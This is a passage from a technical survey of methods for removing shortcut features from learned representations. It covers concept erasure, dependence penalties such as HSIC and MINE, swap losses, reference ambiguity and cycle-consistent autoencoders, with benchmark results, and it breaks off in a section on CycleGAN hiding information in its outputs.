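Later erasure methods can also leave the attribute readable. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested several with nonlinear probes. On language models fine-tuned for the task, the probes still predicted the attribute at 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best of the earlier methods. Their own method replaces the adversary with a statistical measure of dependence, and it reduced the probes' performance to close to chance.

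### Measures of dependence

Such measures can also separate the two parts of a code. The encoder produces $z = (z_s, z_c)$, one classifier predicts the shortcut from $z_s$, and another predicts the label from $z_c$. The loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y, C(z_c)) + \mathrm{CE}(s, C_s(z_s))\big] + \lambda\,D(z_c, z_s),$$

where $D$ measures the dependence between the parts. The shortcut classifier is essential. If $z_s$ determines the colour and $z_c$ is independent of $z_s$, then $z_c$ is independent of the colour too. If $z_s$ were empty, independence would say nothing about the colour.

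**Distance correlation** asks whether images that are far apart in one part of the code also tend to be far apart in the other. For a batch of $N$ images, it computes all pairwise distances within each part, then subtracts row and column averages and adds back the overall average. This gives two matrices, $A$ and $B$, and

$$\mathrm{dCov}(z_c, z_s) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} B_{ij}}, \qquad \mathrm{dCor}(z_c, z_s) = \frac{\mathrm{dCov}(z_c, z_s)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}(z_c, z_c)\,\mathrm{dCov}(z_s, z_s)}}.$$

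Over the whole distribution, distance correlation is zero exactly when the two parts are independent, so it can detect dependence that linear tests miss. The code that is ±1 for green digits and ±2 for red ones, with a random sign, has zero ordinary correlation with colour but a distance correlation of 0.43.

**MINE**, short for "mutual information neural estimation", trains a network $T$ to tell real pairs $(z_c, z_s)$, taken from the same image, from shuffled pairs. It uses the bound

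$$I(z_c; z_s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T}\big].$$

The true mutual information is zero only when the variables are independent, but an estimate of zero shows only that $T$ detected no dependence. MINE therefore has the same weakness as the adversary. Müller and Berens reduce the risk of missing dependence by training $T$ on many more batches than the encoder.

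**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares two distributions using a kernel $k(a,b)$, a similarity score that is highest when $a = b$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z_c, z_c') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z_s, z_s') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_c, z_s'),$$

where a prime marks the code of another, randomly chosen image. With a suitable kernel, it is zero exactly when $z_c$ and $z_s$ have the same distribution. That is not independence. If $z_s$ is a copy of $z_c$, all three averages are equal and the total is zero, although each part determines the other completely. In the estimator that Müller and Berens use, a copy even scores slightly below zero, because the last term includes pairs from the same image. Conversely, two independent parts with different averages get a positive penalty for no good reason.

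MMD is a sensible choice when it compares the right distributions. Comparing the $z_c$ codes of red digits with those of green digits tests whether $z_c$ is independent of colour. Another option is the **Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion** (HSIC), which Akbari and colleagues use. It compares the joint distribution of two variables with what it would be if they were independent, and its estimate for $n$ examples is

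$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \tfrac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH).$$

Here $K$ and $L$ contain the pairwise similarities for each variable, and $H$ subtracts their averages. With suitable kernels, the true value is zero only if the variables are independent.

| Result | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Adversary at chance | This adversary cannot currently read the shortcut |
| Distance correlation of zero | The two parts are independent |
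| MINE estimate of zero | The estimating network found no dependence |
| MMD of zero between the two parts | The two parts have the same distribution |
| HSIC of zero | The two variables are independent |

The guarantees for distance correlation, MMD and HSIC apply to the whole distribution. A small batch gives only a noisy estimate, and it may contain very few shortcut-conflicting examples.

### A benchmark on medical images

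Müller and Berens compared these penalties on the digits with thin or thick pen strokes, on chest X-rays, and on eye scans. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The eye-scan task was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut.

They selected the training images so that label and shortcut matched in 95% of them. They tested each model on three sets: the original one, a balanced one with no correlation between label and shortcut, and an inverted one in which 95% of the images had the combinations that were rare in training. They also tried rebalancing by repeating images from the rare groups, both alone and with each penalty.

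The next table gives the AUROC on the inverted tests as a percentage, so guessing scores 50. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversary | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Adversary, rebalanced | 96 | 72 | 92 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 | 85 | 98 |
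| MINE | 98 | 85 | 97 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 97 | 84 | 97 |
| MMD | 91 | 49 | 82 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 97 | 77 | 93 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing accounted for nearly all of the improvement. It scored 84 alone and 85 with distance correlation, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Distance correlation without rebalancing scored 49, hardly better than ordinary training. This fits the conflict between independence and accuracy, since the label and the shortcut match in 95% of the training images and the two parts of the code ought to be dependent. The batches were also small, and only two or three of the 50 X-rays in each would have conflicted with the shortcut on average.

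MINE's success without rebalancing is harder to explain, because its target is also independence. On the balanced X-rays, a probe predicted the diagnosis from $z_c$ with 80% accuracy and the patient's sex with only 52%. If the 80% also holds in training, the diagnosis information in $z_c$ would be enough to predict sex correctly for about 77% of the training images ($0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20$). The two parts were probably still far from independent in training, so MINE seems to have worked without reaching its target. It also took 501 minutes on the digits, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

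The methods differ much more in what their codes contain. Müller and Berens trained a nearest-neighbour probe to predict the shortcut from the part of the code used to predict the label. The adversarial models have only one code, so the probe used all of it. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the balanced tests, where 50% means no detectable leakage.

| Method | Digits: stroke | Chest X-rays: sex | Eye scans: filter |
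|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversary | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| MINE | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| MMD | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| MMD, rebalanced | 98% | 60% | 96% |

Rebalancing, MINE and rebalanced distance correlation score within a point of each other on the inverted X-rays, but the probe could identify sex with 67% accuracy for one method and 52% to 54% for the other two. This leak does little harm to a classifier trained on rebalanced data, where relying on sex doesn't help. It would matter more under the basic plan, which trains a new classifier on the finished code, because that classifier could pick up the shortcut again if it learned from the original, correlated data.

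In the most striking example, rebalanced MMD, stroke thickness was almost perfectly readable from the digit part of the code, yet the score on the inverted test was 97. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that their penalty is lower when the two parts of the code have the same distribution, and copying the shortcut into both would help lower it.

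All these methods help more when the shortcut is more strongly correlated with the label. On the digits, none did much better than ordinary training unless label and shortcut matched in more than 85% of the images. When they matched in 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points on the inverted test.

### What a decoder adds

Müller and Berens use an encoder without a decoder, and their code has four coordinates in total. The loss requires the code to keep only information about the label and the shortcut. That is enough when the task is known in advance, but a decoder is useful when the code must also serve later tasks.

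Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give the decoder both the code and the true value of the shortcut. Their loss is

$$\lVert x - D(z, s)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z, s).$$

Since the decoder gets the colour separately, the code can omit it without making the reconstruction worse. If the code is a function of the input and is independent of the shortcut, then

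$$I(x;z) = I(x;z\,|\,s) = H(x|s) - H(x|z,s).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the encoder. The second is zero when the decoder can reconstruct the input perfectly, and the code then keeps as much information about the input as any independent code can.

They tested this on BERT encodings of the biographies used in *LEACE*. When gender could be predicted with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, a classifier could still predict profession with about 74% accuracy. At the same level of gender leakage, profession accuracy with Akbari and colleagues' method was 56%, or 61% when the method had the profession labels during erasure.

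The proof assumes that the shortcut is independent of everything else in the input, which is false for the coloured digits. Simai and colleagues simulated a shortcut that depended on one of three hidden variables. As they strengthened the dependence, leakage stayed at chance, but the code gradually lost the variable tied to the shortcut while keeping the other two. With the coloured digits, the code would risk losing shape.

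A decoder can also provide what an adversary lacks, an upper bound on leakage. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) uses this approach. Because the encoder sees only the image, $I(z;s) = I(z;x) - I(z;x\,|\,s)$, and it follows that

$$I(z;s) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \mathbb{E}\log p(x|z,s) - H(x|s).$$

The first two terms are the ordinary VAE loss, with the shortcut as an extra input to the decoder. Because the decoder already receives the colour and the KL term penalises information in the code, storing the colour there increases the penalty without improving reconstruction. The bound is still hard to use as a certificate, because $H(x|s)$ is unknown for real images and a decoder that reconstructs them poorly makes the bound loose.

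*Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) therefore adds an adversary to such a VAE. In theory, an ideal VAE of this kind would produce an independent code without the adversary, but real encoders and decoders are imperfect.

Decoders also have drawbacks. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* notes that a decoder of this kind can be hard to train and usually needs either a complex model or unrealistic assumptions about the data, and proposes a method without one. Reconstruction also preserves unlabelled shortcuts. To reconstruct a chest X-ray, for example, the decoder needs information about the metal token in the corner as well as the lungs.

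### A linear autoencoder for Waterbirds

Darbinyan and colleagues avoid the cost of reconstructing images by applying an autoencoder to the features of a pretrained image network. Their encoder and decoder are both linear. The encoder divides the features $h$ into a core part $z_c$, a background part $z_s$ and a remainder, which holds whatever else the decoder needs. The loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(y, \hat y) + \mathrm{CE}(s, \hat s) + 10\,\lVert \hat h - h\rVert + 50\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z_c, z_s),$$

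where $\hat y$ and $\hat s$ are linear predictions from $z_c$ and $z_s$, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. They train it on rebalanced data, in which bird and background are unrelated.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy for linear classifiers on three pretrained networks. The last column is a reference for comparison. Darbinyan and colleagues trained those classifiers on part of the test set, where birds and backgrounds are unrelated, and tested them on the rest. They call the result an upper bound.

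| Pretrained network | All features | Core part | Core part, 20 main directions | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 78.7% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 87.4% | 90.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 94.6% |

The third column gives results using only the 20 directions in which the core part varies most. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that this helps because the encoder shrinks the background directions without eliminating them. That would leave a faint copy of the background, like the one Pal and colleagues suspected in Chroma-VAE, and discarding the low-variance directions seems to remove some of it. Doing the same to the original ResNet-50 features lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3%, because background was among their main directions.

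The choice of pretrained network mattered more than the autoencoder. DINOv2 with no shortcut removal did better than ResNet-50 with the full removal method. The results don't include a linear classifier trained on the original features with the groups rebalanced. Rebalancing did well on the X-rays, so it might account for much of the gain.

### An autoencoder with R-LACE projections

Anand and Xu, in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms by Obstructing Classifiers*, build the removal step into the autoencoder. They use R-LACE ("relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure"), which finds the projection that most hinders a linear classifier:

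$$\min_\theta \max_P \sum_i \ell\big(s_i, \theta^\top P z_i\big).$$

The projection $P$ deletes a fixed number of directions from the code, and $\theta$ denotes the classifier's weights. The data are digits from 0 to 9, each randomly coloured red, green or blue. The code is split into two equal halves, one for the digit and one for the colour. One projection deletes a single direction from the digit half to remove colour, and another does the same to the colour half to remove the digit. The decoder receives both projected halves, and training alternates between the autoencoder and the projections.

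The table shows what linear probes could read from each half. Chance is about 33% for colour and 10% for the digit.

| Coordinates in each half | Reconstruction loss | Digit from digit half | Colour from digit half | Digit from colour half | Colour from colour half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 12% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 42% | 31% | 10% | 66% |
| 3 | 0.009 | 42% | 38% | 32% | 94% |
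| 5 | 0.006 | 74% | 48% | 39% | 99% |

With one coordinate per half, the projections delete the entire code. With two, neither half leaks, but the digit half predicts the digit poorly. Larger halves hold more useful information but also leak more. In the largest version, a linear probe can identify the digit from the colour half 39% of the time, so Anand and Xu overstate the separation when they describe this version as effectively disentangled.

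The leakage probably comes from deleting too few directions. *LEACE* proved that the average code must be the same for every value of the feature to stop every linear probe from predicting it. The averages for three colours generally differ along two directions, and the averages for ten digits can differ along as many as nine, so deleting one direction is rarely enough.

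## Swapping parts of the code between images

Adversaries and dependence penalties need a shortcut label for every training image, while a swap loss needs only pairs of images that share one factor, without that factor's value. If two images show the same shape, the decoder should still reproduce both after the parts of their codes that store shape are swapped.

### The swap loss on two digits

Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, train an autoencoder in this way. Its code has a common part $z_c$, for the factor that the two images share, and a varying part $z_v$, for everything else. For a pair $x_1, x_2$, the loss is

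$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x_1 - D(z_v(x_1), z_c(x_2))\rVert^2 + \lVert x_2 - D(z_v(x_2), z_c(x_1))\rVert^2\Big].$$

For shortcut removal, the most useful pairs have the same shape but different colours, such as a red 7 and a green 7 with identical strokes. The common part of the code, which goes to the final classifier, should then hold the shape, and the varying part should hold the colour. The table shows the loss for four possible codes. As in the lens example, inked pixels are pure red or pure green, so drawing one in the wrong colour adds 2 to the squared error.

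| Varying part | Common part | Output for the red 7 | Loss per inked pixel, both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Shape | Red 7 | 0 |
| Nothing | Shape and colour | Green 7 | 4 |
| Colour | Shape, and a copy of the colour that the decoder ignores | Red 7 | 0 |
| Shape and colour | Anything, because the decoder ignores it | Red 7 | 0 |

In the second row, the loss works as intended. Only the common part stores colour, so the swap gives each digit the other's colour, and the resulting error pushes training to move colour into the varying part.

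In the third row the loss is zero even though colour has leaked into the common part. The decoder takes the colour from the varying part and does not use the copy, but a classifier trained on the common part could use it. A consistency loss $\lVert z_c(x_1) - z_c(x_2)\rVert^2$ would penalise the copy. Szabó and colleagues prove that the common part can exclude the varying factor, but their proof requires the two common parts to be equal, and their training loss has no term to enforce this. Even with such a term, a shrunken copy of the colour would add very little to the penalty, like the faint copy in Chroma-VAE.

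### Degenerate codes

The last row of the table is a degenerate code, and the proof that it satisfies the swap loss takes one line. Make the varying part large enough to hold the whole image, so that $z_v(x) = x$, and let the decoder return its first input, $D(a, b) = a$. Then

$$D(z_v(x_1), z_c(x_2)) = x_1 \quad\text{and}\quad D(z_v(x_2), z_c(x_1)) = x_2,$$

so both terms of the loss are zero whatever the common part contains. The consistency loss doesn't help, because a constant common part makes it zero too. Szabó and colleagues call this kind of failure the "shortcut problem", where "shortcut" means a flaw in the training objective and not a feature of the data.

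The same flaw affects methods that work without pairs. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) considers images sorted into domains, such as digits in different writing styles. Its method requires the common part to have the same distribution in every domain and to be independent of the varying part, but a constant common part meets both requirements.

One remedy is to make the varying part too small to hold the whole image. Szabó and colleagues tested this on computer-rendered cars, with the type of car as the common factor and the viewpoint as the varying one. They trained on about 3,000 types, each rendered from 24 directions. With the swap loss alone, the decoder could combine one car's type with another's viewpoint when the varying part had 2 coordinates, but the results got worse at 16 and 128. Finding the right size takes trial and error. Shrestha and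 Fu instead start with more coordinates than necessary and minimise the number that the varying part uses. They prove that this recovers both factors if the factors are independent and the domains differ enough in style.

### A discriminator that sees pairs

The other remedy leaves the varying part large and adds a discriminator $Q$, a network that learns to tell real pairs of images from fake ones. Take a third image $x_3$, chosen independently of the first two, and decode its varying part with the common part of $x_1$:

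$$x_{3\to1} = D(z_v(x_3), z_c(x_1)).$$

The discriminator receives either the real pair $(x_1, x_2)$ or the fake pair $(x_1, x_{3\to1})$, and training adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(x_1, x_2)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - Q(x_1, x_{3\to1})\big)\big].$$

The encoder and decoder minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$, with $\lambda = 1$ in the experiments.

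Suppose $x_1$ is a red 7 and $x_3$ is a green 3. With a degenerate code, the output is just the green 3, regardless of the 7. This is a realistic image, so a discriminator could identify it as fake only by comparing it with the red 7, since the two images in a real pair always have the same shape.

In a later version of the work, *Understanding Degeneracies and Ambiguities in Attribute Transfer* (2018), Szabó and colleagues prove that a degenerate code cannot be a global optimum. Here $c(x)$ denotes the true common factor of an image $x$, which in this case is its shape.

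1. At the global optimum, fake pairs have the same distribution as real pairs.
2. The images in a real pair have the same shape, so $\mathbb{E}\,|c(x_1) - c(x_2)|^2 = 0$.
3. Since the distributions are equal, the same average over fake pairs is also zero: $\mathbb{E}\,|c(x_1) - c(x_{3\to1})|^2 = 0$.
4. A squared difference is never negative, so $c(x_{3\to1}) = c(x_1)$ with probability 1.
5. The third image carries no information about the shape of $x_1$, so the decoder must get it from $z_c(x_1)$.

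The proof assumes that training reaches the global optimum, which adversarial training often fails to do. It also assumes that the shapes of $x_1$ and $x_3$ and the colours of all three images are all independent. The first step needs this because, with a correct code, $x_{3\to1}$ has the colour of a randomly chosen image, and the colour of $x_2$ has the same distribution only if colour is unrelated to shape.

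On the rendered cars, the discriminator kept the quality of the combined images steady at 2, 16 and 128 coordinates. With 1,024 coordinates in each part, Szabó and colleagues used nearest neighbours to find images with the same viewpoint or car type. They scored the results by mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. The varying part scored 0.50 for viewpoint and the common part scored 0.20 for car type. They didn't test the common part on viewpoint, which would show whether viewpoint information had leaked into it.

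### Reference ambiguity

A code that isn't degenerate can still go wrong in a way that neither loss detects. Suppose there are two equally common types of car, $c = 0$ and $c = 1$, and the viewpoint $v$ is an angle spread evenly between −180° and 180°. Let $f(v, c)$ be the image of a car of type $c$ from angle $v$. The obvious code stores $v$ and $c$. Another code mirrors the angle for cars of type 0:

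$$z_v = (2c - 1)\,v, \qquad z_c = c, \qquad D(a, c) = f\big((2c-1)\,a,\; c\big).$$

This code passes all the checks:

- **Swap loss.** The images in a pair show the same type of car, so the decoder applies the same mirroring as the encoder and cancels it. Since $(2c-1)^2 = 1$, the output is $f(v_1, c) = x_1$ and the loss is zero.
- **Pair discriminator.** An evenly spread angle is still evenly spread after mirroring. The image $x_{3\to1}$ therefore shows the right type of car from an evenly distributed angle, just as $x_2$ does.
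- **Independence.** The varying part has the same distribution for both types, so it is statistically independent of car type. A penalty such as HSIC would be zero.

But the same varying part corresponds to different angles for the two types. A car of type 0 at 30° has a varying part of −30°. If the decoder combines this with type 1, it draws a car at −30°, seen from the opposite side.

Szabó and colleagues call this "reference ambiguity", because each type of car has its own frame of reference for the angle. They prove that it can arise whenever two values of the varying factor are equally likely, because the encoder can exchange the codes for those two values in some types of car and leave them unchanged in others. No learning algorithm can rule this out from pairs of this kind alone, even with an unlimited number of them.

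The coloured digits have the same problem. If red and green are equally common for every shape, the varying part could be +1 for red 5–9s and green 0–4s, and −1 for all other digits. Like the agreement code in the earlier comparison of definitions, it would then record whether shape and colour agree rather than the colour itself.

### How often networks fall into the ambiguity

Szabó and colleagues looked for the ambiguity by training networks with both losses and inspecting images that combined parts from two sources.

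| Images | Common factor | Varying factor | Ambiguity seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Digit | Handwriting | No |
| Cartoon characters | Character | Pose | No |
| Photographs of birds | Species | Pose | No |
| Cars and motorcycles, white background | Type | Viewpoint | No |
| Cars, random photographs as background | Type | Viewpoint and background | Yes, in a minority of cases |
| Chairs | Type | Viewpoint | Yes, some chairs were flipped |
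| Boats | Type | Viewpoint | Yes, between large and thin boats |

They found none in CelebA portraits either, so trained networks often avoid a failure that the theory allows. Szabó and colleagues suggest that objects of similar shape tend to share a frame of reference. That would explain why viewpoints transferred correctly between large boats but not between large boats and thinner ones.

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, found a similar gap between theory and practice. They split disentanglement into two properties. For digits, "consistency" means that the shape stays the same in the decoded image as long as the shape part of the code does. "Restrictiveness" means that changing the shape part changes nothing except the shape. They prove that matching the distribution of same-shape pairs guarantees consistency but not restrictiveness.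 The mirrored cars are consistent, because the type part alone determines the type, but not restrictive, because changing the type also flips the viewpoint.

In 864 models trained on images of simple 3D shapes, however, the two properties were strongly correlated, even though each model's training targeted only one of them. The training data cannot explain this, so Shu and colleagues attribute it to the tendencies of the networks, but they leave the reason open. The correlation is encouraging, but it offers little assurance for a new dataset, particularly since the ambiguity appeared in Szabó and colleagues' car images only after they added backgrounds.

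Inspecting combined images also misses some leaks. *CLEAR* (2025) uses swapping only as a test. It decodes a grid in which each row keeps one image's content and each column keeps another's style. The grid shows which parts of the code the decoder uses, but it cannot reveal copied information that the decoder ignores.

### Dual Swap Disentangling

Pairs of images that show different types of car from the same viewpoint remove the ambiguity. If a car of type 0 and a car of type 1 both appear at 30°, their mirrored codes have varying parts of −30° and 30°. Exchanging these would flip both cars and raise the swap loss. Shu and colleagues prove that having pairs for both factors guarantees both properties. Pairs with a shared viewpoint also rule out the degenerate code, because exchanging a part that holds everything would exchange the whole images. However, someone has to match viewpoints across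 different types of car, which is the labelling work that Szabó and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Swap Disentangling*, use a separate group of pairs for every factor. Their code has $n$ parts, and for a pair that shares factor $k$ they exchange only part $k$. The loss adds the swap error, with a weight of 5, to the ordinary reconstruction error. To save on labels, they also use pairs with no known factor in common:

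1. Encode both images, exchange a randomly chosen part, and decode.
2. Encode the two resulting images, exchange the same part back, and decode again.
3. Penalise the difference between the final images and the originals.

This is a kind of cycle loss, which checks that a change followed by its reverse restores the input. It cannot enforce separation without the labelled pairs. If the swapped part of the code holds all the information, the first swap turns each image into the other, the second turns it back, and the loss is zero.

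Feng and colleagues offer a proof that every part of the code contains only its own factor if the factors are independent and each has labelled pairs. They seem to assume that the decoder uses everything in the code. Without this assumption, a part could also hold a copy of another factor that the decoder ignores, and every loss would still be zero.

Their main numerical test used generated digits with three factors: the digit, its angle and its stroke thickness. Each factor had five coordinates in the code. A nearest-neighbour classifier was then tested on recognising real handwritten digits from the codes.

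| Method | Accuracy from the digit part | Accuracy from the whole code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 66% | 93% |
| Dual swap, half the pairs labelled | 76% | 91% |
| Dual swap, all pairs labelled | 74% | 90% |

High accuracy here is only weak evidence of separation, because five coordinates of the ordinary autoencoder gave 66% even though it had no designated digit part. The gap between 76% and 91% suggests that the angle and thickness parts also hold information about the digit.

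The second exchange helped. Without it, exchanging the digit parts of two images also appeared to transfer the angle. With it, the angle stayed correct when 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% or 70% of the pairs had labels, but not at the other rates, so more labels did not reliably produce a cleaner split.

### Which part to give the classifier

When paired images share a shape, the classifier receives the common part of the code. If the common parts are exactly equal for every pair, and the pairs cover all colours of each shape, this part can depend only on shape. When paired images share a colour instead, the shape ends up in the varying part, which is not guaranteed to depend only on shape.

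The less useful pairs are often easier to collect. Any two X-rays from the same hospital share the shortcut, but a pair that differs only in the hospital would require the same patient to be X-rayed at both hospitals while in the same condition.

The correlation that creates the shortcut also weakens the method. In the coloured digits, 70% of 5–9s are red and 70% of 0–4s are green, so two random images of the same shape differ in colour 42% of the time. If shape and colour agreed in 99% of images, only 2% of pairs would differ in colour, and storing colour in the common part would add very little to the training loss. If they always agreed, every pair would share the same colour, and no swap or consistency loss could remove colour from the common part.

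The pair discriminator has a worse problem, because correlation makes the correct code suboptimal. In a real pair of 7s, the second 7 is red 70% of the time. With a correct code, the fake 7 gets its colour from a random third image, so it is red only 50% of the time, and the discriminator can detect the difference. If the varying part instead records whether shape and colour agree, the fake 7 is red 70% of the time, like a real one, because shape and colour agree in 70% of images of either shape. The swap loss is also zero, so the training loss favours reference ambiguity over the correct code.

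For same-shape pairs, this spoils only the varying part, which the classifier isn't given. For same-colour pairs, the same calculation puts the agreement code in the part the classifier is given. Agreement alone doesn't predict the label, so the classifier would be right 50% of the time. Rebalancing the data would restore independence, but it requires the colour labels that the pairs were meant to replace.

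There are guarantees for the common part that don't require independence. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, create pairs by altering images, for example by changing their colours, and use no decoder. Their loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_c(x_1) - z_c(x_2)\rVert^2 - H(z_c(x_1)),$$

where the entropy $H$ is large when the codes are spread out, which prevents a constant code. They prove that the minimum keeps all the shared information and none of the rest, even if style depends on content. The conditions include that every aspect of style sometimes changes and that the common part has the right number of coordinates. If it has too many, it uses the spare ones for style.

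In their simulations, when style depended on content, a regression on the learned code explained 99% of the variation in content and 80% of the variation in style. When style did not depend on content, it explained only 7% of the variation in style. Some of the 80% comes from spare capacity in the code, but some would remain even in a perfect code, because content predicts style, just as shape predicts colour. A regression like this can't separate the two causes on its own.

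A code without the shortcut feature may also lack the core feature in practice. On rendered scenes with seven kinds of object, making the code insensitive to colour distortion removed nearly all information about the background colour, but a linear classifier could identify the object only 42% of the time. Cropping the images as well raised its accuracy to between 97% and 100%.

Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extend the guarantee to the varying part in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*. Instead of independence, they assume that small changes in content and small changes in style move the image in perpendicular directions. If the directions are only roughly perpendicular, the common part is still free of style, but the varying part can contain traces of content. They group images into domains instead of pairs and assume that content has the same distribution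 in every domain. Using red digits and green digits as domains would violate this assumption, because 5–9s are more common among the red ones.

Once a code separates the factors, swapping can also supply missing training examples. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) trains for a while, then combines the core part of each image's code with the shortcut part of another random image's code and trains its classifiers on the results. Combining the shape part of a red 7 with the colour part of a green 3 represents a green 7, a shortcut-conflicting example that may be rare in the data. This needs no decoder, but if the shape part still contains a copy of the colour, the combined code encodes red as well as green.

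## Cycle consistency and information hidden in reconstructions

A swap loss compares images, so it can't detect a copy of the colour that the decoder ignores. Some cycle losses can, because they compare codes. The forward cycle encodes an image and decodes the result, with the usual reconstruction loss $\lVert D(E(x)) - x\rVert$. The backward cycle decodes a code into an image and encodes that image again, with the loss $\lVert E(D(z)) - z\rVert$.

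### The cycle-consistent VAE

*Disentangling Factors of Variation with Cycle-Consistent Variational Auto-Encoders* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2018) uses both cycles in a VAE whose code has a common part $z_c$ and a varying part $z_v$. The forward cycle is the swap loss on pairs that share a factor, plus a KL penalty on $z_v$. When the images in each pair share a colour, $z_v$ should hold the shape, so the final classifier takes $z_v$ as input.

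The backward cycle has three steps:

1. Draw a random varying part $a$ from a standard normal distribution.
2. Decode it twice, with the common parts of two randomly chosen images $x_1$ and $x_2$.
3. Encode both results and penalise the difference between their varying parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{back}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert z_v\big(D(a, z_c(x_1))\big) - z_v\big(D(a, z_c(x_2))\big)\big\rVert_1 .$$

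If $x_1$ is red and $x_2$ is green, the decoder should produce the same shape in both colours. Any trace of colour in the varying part then makes the two codes differ. This loss trains only the encoder, because the decoder could otherwise lower it by producing the same image twice.

A degenerate code, in which the decoder ignores the common part, also has a backward loss of zero, because the two decoded images are identical. The KL penalty discourages this code, because storing the colour in the varying part increases the penalty, while storing it in the common part does not. Once the decoder takes the colour from the common part, the backward loss can remove the copy from the varying part.

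The backward loss also doesn't penalize reference ambiguity. Suppose the varying part records only whether shape and colour agree. Decoding "agree" with red gives a red digit from 5–9, and decoding it with green gives a green digit from 0–4. Both images encode to "agree" again, so the loss is zero.

Jha and colleagues tested for leakage with pairs from the same class, such as two 7s. They trained a small neural network to predict the class from the varying part of the representation, which should exclude class information, so lower accuracy is better. They compared their method with Szabó and colleagues' adversarial method and an earlier adversarial VAE by Mathieu and colleagues.

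| Images | Coordinates in varying part | Szabó and colleagues | Adversarial VAE | Cycle-consistent VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 96.1% | 66.8% | 17.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 98.1% | 72.2% | 26.6% |
| Game characters | 512 | 99.6% | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| 15 rendered objects | 64 | 100.0% | 89.2% | 57.2% |

Szabó and colleagues' method produced convincing combined images even though almost every digit could be identified from the varying part, so the decoder must have been ignoring the copy of the digit's identity stored there. The backward cycle removed most of this leak on the digits, where chance accuracy is 10%. But the rendered objects could still be identified from the varying part 57.2% of the time, far above the chance level of about 7%, and on the game characters the adversarial VAE did just as well as the backward cycle.

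### Why a cycle loss removes nothing by itself

If $D(E(x)) = x$ for every image, the code determines the whole image, including its colour. Adding the backward loss doesn't change this, because any encoder with an exact inverse satisfies both cycles, even one that copies the image unchanged. Cycle losses can help determine which part of the code holds the colour, but they can't remove it from the code if reconstruction is perfect.

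A code that looks greyscale can still contain colour information. Suppose the encoder must turn a coloured digit into a greyscale one from which the decoder restores the original. The encoder could make one corner pixel slightly brighter for red digits than for green ones. The image would still look grey, the reconstruction would be perfect, and a classifier trained on the grey images could use that pixel to predict the colour.

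### Hidden signals in CycleGAN

This happened in CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. It trains one network $F$ to turn aerial photographs into maps and another, $G$, to turn maps into photographs. Discriminators push the outputs to look like real maps and photographs, and a cycle loss $\lVert G(F(x)) - x\rVert + \lVert F(G(y)) - y\rVert$ penalizes differences between each image and its reconstruction after both translations.

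Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the reconstructed photograph had every dot in the right place. Several tests showed where the information was:

- **Contrast.** Amplifying local contrast revealed a fine pattern in areas of the generated map that looked blank.
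- **Noise.** Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Smoother noise had little effect, so most of the information was in fine detail. JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction.
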